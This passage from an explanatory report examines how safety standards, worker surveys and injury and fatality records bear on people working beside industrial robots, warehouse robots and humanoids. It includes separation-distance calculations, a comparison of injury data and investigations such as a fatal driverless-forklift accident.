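v_h is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres a second for someone walking, and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking, C allows for a hand getting past the sensor before the hand is detected, and Z covers errors in measuring position. If an arm moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, and C and Z total 30 centimetres, S is about 1.2 metres.

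At the tea counter, the person is always closer than that, so an arm under this rule would hardly move while anyone was making tea. The designers would have to use force limiting and accept a slower arm. A humanoid that needs two seconds to sit down would have to detect a walking person more than 3 metres away, even before the other terms are added.

The force limits depend on the part of the body. The 2016 specification allowed a steady force of 140 newtons on the hand or the chest and twice that in a brief knock. To turn this into a speed, engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k and set the energy of the collision equal to the energy the spring stores:

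v = F / √(μk)

F is the permitted force, and μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_R, with that of the body part, m_H, as 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H). For a robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, the specification's values for the body give a top speed of about 1.4 metres a second if it might hit a hand, and 0.6 if it might hit a chest. The limit is higher for a hand because it is light and gets knocked aside, while a chest stays in place. The calculation ignores sharp edges, which have separate pressure limits. In the 2025 edition, the contact limits are in an annex that ISO labels informative, so they are guidance, but the main text has a section on checking them.

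### Machines the standard leaves out

When a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's movement. The standard also excludes medical uses, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so it does not apply to the hospital delivery robot or NEO.

Existing safety standards do not fully cover balancing robots in industry. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility itself proposed developing a new standard. This is normal, since makers know the hazards best, but it gives a company with a product to sell an early say in what counts as safe.

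The result so far is ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so it still needs a wider vote before publication. In early December 2026, Robotics & Automation News described the standards for humanoids as still in development. The draft covers only the robot, and a second part on safe installation will come later. A factory that takes down the barrier in 2027 may have to do so before either part is published.

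### Safe by the standard and still confusing

A few requirements in ISO 10218-2 help people anticipate a robot. Its sections on status lights, warning signals and protection against unexpected starts help a worker know that the arm is on or about to move. None of its headings covers whether the worker can tell where the arm is going, or whether they rely on it when they shouldn't. The arm at the tea counter, which twisted about and left people leaning back to wait, could meet every limit on speed, distance and force.

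Force is easier to test than predictability or trust because an inspector can measure it with a gauge and get the same answer twice. A rule on predictability might require that nine out of ten new workers can name the robot arm's target by the time the arm is halfway there, but the result would change with where they stood and what else was on the table. Trust is even harder to test because it depends on what the worker has seen the robot do since the inspection. Sárosi's review found the same imbalance in research on humanoids.

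## What workers report and what accident records show

Researchers can ask workers about trust, which an inspector cannot measure directly, and about how much say they have over their own work. Official records of deaths and injuries show some of the cases in which coordination failed badly.

### Robots, conveyors and carts

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, analysed a survey of 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one US online retailer, where people do the same job with three kinds of equipment. In some warehouses, workers pull carts along the shelves by hand, and in others a conveyor belt carries boxes past them. The rest use mobile robots, which either carry goods around the building alongside the workers or bring whole shelves to a worker at a fixed station.

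Compared with the cart workers, people in the robot warehouses reported less say over their tasks, less variety, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and less job security. They were also less satisfied, more alienated and more inclined to quit. Their answers were similar to the conveyor workers' answers.

Although the robots do the hauling, people in the robot warehouses did not report significantly lower physical demands than cart workers. Kowalski's explanation is that workers still have to take every item off the shelf, and that the robots did not bring higher productivity targets. Kowalski thinks the other complaints come mostly from a loss of control. Workers can start and stop a robot, but they can't choose its route, and they have to wait for it before beginning the next task. In teamwork terms, the robot does more of the directing than the person does. People at fixed stations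 reported worse physical demands, support and job security than people who moved around with a robot.

Some of the effects reached people who never used the robots. Workers elsewhere in the same buildings felt about as insecure in their jobs and as poorly supported by colleagues as those who worked with the robots.

The company chose which warehouses got robots. Kowalski found little sign that it had picked sites with worse jobs or gloomier staff, but with only 16 buildings, a few bad managers could affect the comparison. The survey left out anyone who had already quit and had no question about whether people trusted the robots.

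Other accounts from warehouse workers are more mixed. For a study of injuries at Amazon, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran also read thousands of workers' online posts. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older sites, but also described repetition, burnout and much higher targets. People who post online about their jobs may not be typical. One Amazon worker told Fortune (2019) about hearing robots but not seeing where they would come from. The worker wore a belt that made the robots halt, which addresses the danger but doesn't help the person predict their movements.

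### Trust in a robot people may never have used

Surveys that do ask about trust often go to people who do not work beside the robot. *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* reports a survey of experts on cobots, who gave their highest average rating, 4.10, to the statement that cobots do exactly as instructed. Their ratings of cobots as good teammates averaged below 3.30. Experts apparently trust a cobot more as a machine than as a partner, which fits how factories use them. Because the survey asked experts about cobots in general, it does not show how workers view the particular cobots they work beside.

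For *What Makes People Use Social Robots?*, 236 people gave their first impressions of a robot online, rated how trustworthy it seemed and said whether they would like to interact with it. Opinion poll questions are even more general. In *People are warming up to robots at work*, Hale (2026) reports growing public support for workplace robots but little confidence in them for jobs that need empathy. Such answers can help predict who will accept a new robot, but not what the same people will do after it has worked well for a month, because in the models and experiments experience changes trust the most.

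### Two hundred and one cooking robots

Users have at least seen their robot succeed and fail. In *What Makes People Trust Robots?*, Nandi (2026) describes a survey of 201 users of cooking robots in China, recruited through online communities. Greater trust was associated with the robot's competence, its apparent empathy, a feeling of give and take, and assurances from institutions. The researchers also modelled how trust relates to perceived risk, the intention to adopt a cooking robot, and the use of one.

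A link between trust and intended use is very weak evidence about reliance. Two owners could both rate their trust in the robot and their intention to keep using it at 6 out of 7, yet rely on it very differently. One might go out to the garden while the oil heats, while the other stays by the hob with a hand near the switch.

A correlation also can't show whether owners trust a robot too much. If every owner's trust score were two points higher than the robot deserved, the correlation with intended use would be the same, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. And because the same person gives both answers in one sitting, people who like gadgets will tend to score high on both.

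The robots' own logs could fill the gap, by showing whether owners step in more often when the food is about to burn.

### Who dies, and doing what

Accident records, by contrast, describe what happened but rarely what anyone expected. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and confirmed 41 deaths. Thirty-four involved fixed robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

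At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions include the specific task for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of the 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are dangerous partly because the robot has often already stopped and looks switched off, but fixing the fault can start it moving again.

Maintenance was recorded in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. The increase may not be real, because the descriptions became more detailed over the period. The share that included the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%, so some maintenance work was probably missing from the earlier records.

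Even the total is uncertain. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety where Layne worked, had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that injury records have no standard code for robots, so any count depends on the search terms and on what the researchers accept as a robot.

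### Injuries, and the question of cobots

Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) draws on severe injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US safety regulator. Fixed robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers many more injuries, most of them minor. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work.

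| | Deaths (Layne) | Severe accidents (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*) | Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Cases | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Fixed robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| Type of robot unclear | none | none | 7% |

Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, caused 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so it could not have prevented the injury even if it had been able to predict people perfectly.

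Reviewers in the Ohio study classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative" based on the kind of work, such as assembly, welding or handling materials with a robot, so the figure doesn't show that cobots cause most robot injuries. They judged the work from descriptions of one to three sentences, and in more than half of all claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Many of the claims date from the early 2000s, before powered cobots were common in factories. None of the three analyses counts cobots separately, so they can't show whether cobots are more or less dangerous than fenced machines.

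Claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think safety standards and better technology contributed. That is plausible, but Ohio also lost manufacturing jobs over the period, and the pandemic interrupted work in 2020. The data leave out employers that insure themselves, and these may include some of the largest users of robots.

### Are robotic warehouses safer?

Amazon and its critics have published opposite findings on whether its robotic sites have more injuries than its other sites. OnLabor cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% above the rate at its other sites. GeekWire reports Amazon's own figures for 2022, in which robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable incidents and 18% fewer lost-time incidents. Amazon did not disclose how many sites it compared. Both sides used simple averages,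 so differences in the buildings, the goods or the experience of the staff could account for either result.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran made a more careful comparison, using yearly records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, and as non-severe if the worker kept working, often with lighter duties. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

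With changes of that size, robots would increase total injuries if non-severe injuries made up more than about a third of the total beforehand, and would otherwise reduce them. Someone who looks only at lost working time will conclude that robots make warehouses safer, even if more people are getting hurt.

The main suspected cause of the extra injuries is the pace of work. Carrier Management (2020) reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found Amazon expected workers to scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. The online posts describe a difference of two to three times in some cases. Burtch and colleagues also found that during the busiest sales periods, sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at others, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. This pattern would be expected if a faster pace were causing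 the injuries, and a permanent difference between the buildings would not easily explain it.

Another possible explanation is that similar injuries are classified differently. If robotic sites have more light jobs to offer, a worker with a sprained wrist might keep working there but go home from an older site. The injury would then count as non-severe at the robotic site and severe at the older one. Suppose a warehouse had three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. With the reported changes, it would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe. Reclassification could account for at most 1.2 of the 2.3 extra non-severe injuries, leaving about half unexplained. If severe injuries had initially been twice as common as non-severe ones, reclassification could account for the whole increase.

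At the retailer that Kowalski studied, productivity standards were about the same with robots, conveyors and carts. If pace caused the rise in minor injuries at Amazon, this retailer's robotic warehouses should not show a similar rise. Comparing their injury records would test whether the harm comes from the robots or from the targets that managers set once they have them.

### The forklift that restarted

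Investigations of individual accidents come closest to showing how coordination fails. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a death in December 2015 at a water-bottling plant where driverless forklifts moved pallets around the warehouse. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm. The forklift restarted by itself as soon as the obstacle was gone, unless someone had pressed the emergency stop.

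Strips of plastic wrapping often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, where the sensors detected them as obstacles. Other employees said this frequently set off the alarms. On the day of the accident, an alarm sounded while a 45-year-old dock coordinator was in the warehouse. Shortly afterwards, a colleague heard noises over the radio, looked in and saw him slumped over a forklift. The forklift began to move again, and the colleague ran over and pressed the emergency stop. The coordinator died of his injuries.

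Nobody saw how the accident began. Investigators believe that the man reached under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop, and that he was kneeling or bending outside the area the sensors covered. With the plastic gone, the forks came down on him. The report presents this as a preliminary account of the cause.

If it is right, the vehicle had detected the plastic but not the man, who unintentionally signalled it to continue by removing the plastic. The manufacturer's manual required an emergency stop first, and signs on the vehicle warned people not to stand under the forks. The investigators recommended training and spot checks. But a procedure that people have to remember every time is a weak defence when the same harmless-looking fault keeps recurring. A forklift that restarted only when someone standing clear pressed a button would not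 depend on anyone's memory, though it would stand idle for longer.

### A live cell and an accidental command

In 1984 a worker entered the enclosure of a robot that served a die-casting machine. Layne reports that the arm struck the worker, who had not shut off the power or locked the system to keep it from starting. OSHA's *Robotics* page adds that the worker had gone in to do maintenance and was pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole. Neither account explains why the worker left the power on. They may have mistaken a pause for a shutdown, or expected to stay clear of the arm. The worker's position suggests another difficulty, because someone watching a robot's gripper can easily forget that its other end swings too.

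That robot had no working means of detecting a person in its way. Neither did the parts-retrieval arm that struck and killed a worker at a car plant in 1979, in what Layne describes as the first robot-related death in the United States. The arm kept operating after it hit the worker, and half an hour passed before anyone found the body.

This kind of accident can also happen when a person controls the machine directly. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator who wore the controller for a demolition robot at the waist. While trying to move the power cable, the operator bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned the operator against a wall. The machine had followed its command exactly, but the operator had not meant to give one. The operator had not put the machine into emergency stop before handling the cable, so, like the forklift, it was standing still but ready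 to move.

### What never reaches the records

These cases entered the records because someone died or suffered a serious injury. If workers at the bottling plant had cleared plastic from a live forklift a hundred times without harm, the injury data would not show it. Those near misses would still matter, because each one could lead a worker to think the emergency stop was unnecessary. A company could find them by comparing the forklifts' logs of obstacle stops with their logs of emergency stops.

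The records also don't show how long people spent within reach of the robots. Deaths in Layne's data stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but it could also mean that most of the new robots stood behind fences or in other countries.

The newest robots have worked too few hours for even a perfect injury record to show much about their safety. Suppose Agility's humanoid Digit injured nobody in its first 65,000 hours of work. By a standard statistical rule, a record of no injuries in N hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 3/N per hour. For 65,000 hours, that is about nine injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, which is higher than the union coalition's figure for Amazon's robotic warehouses. The record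 would be even weaker evidence about the safety of working beside Digit, because the robot has worked behind barriers.
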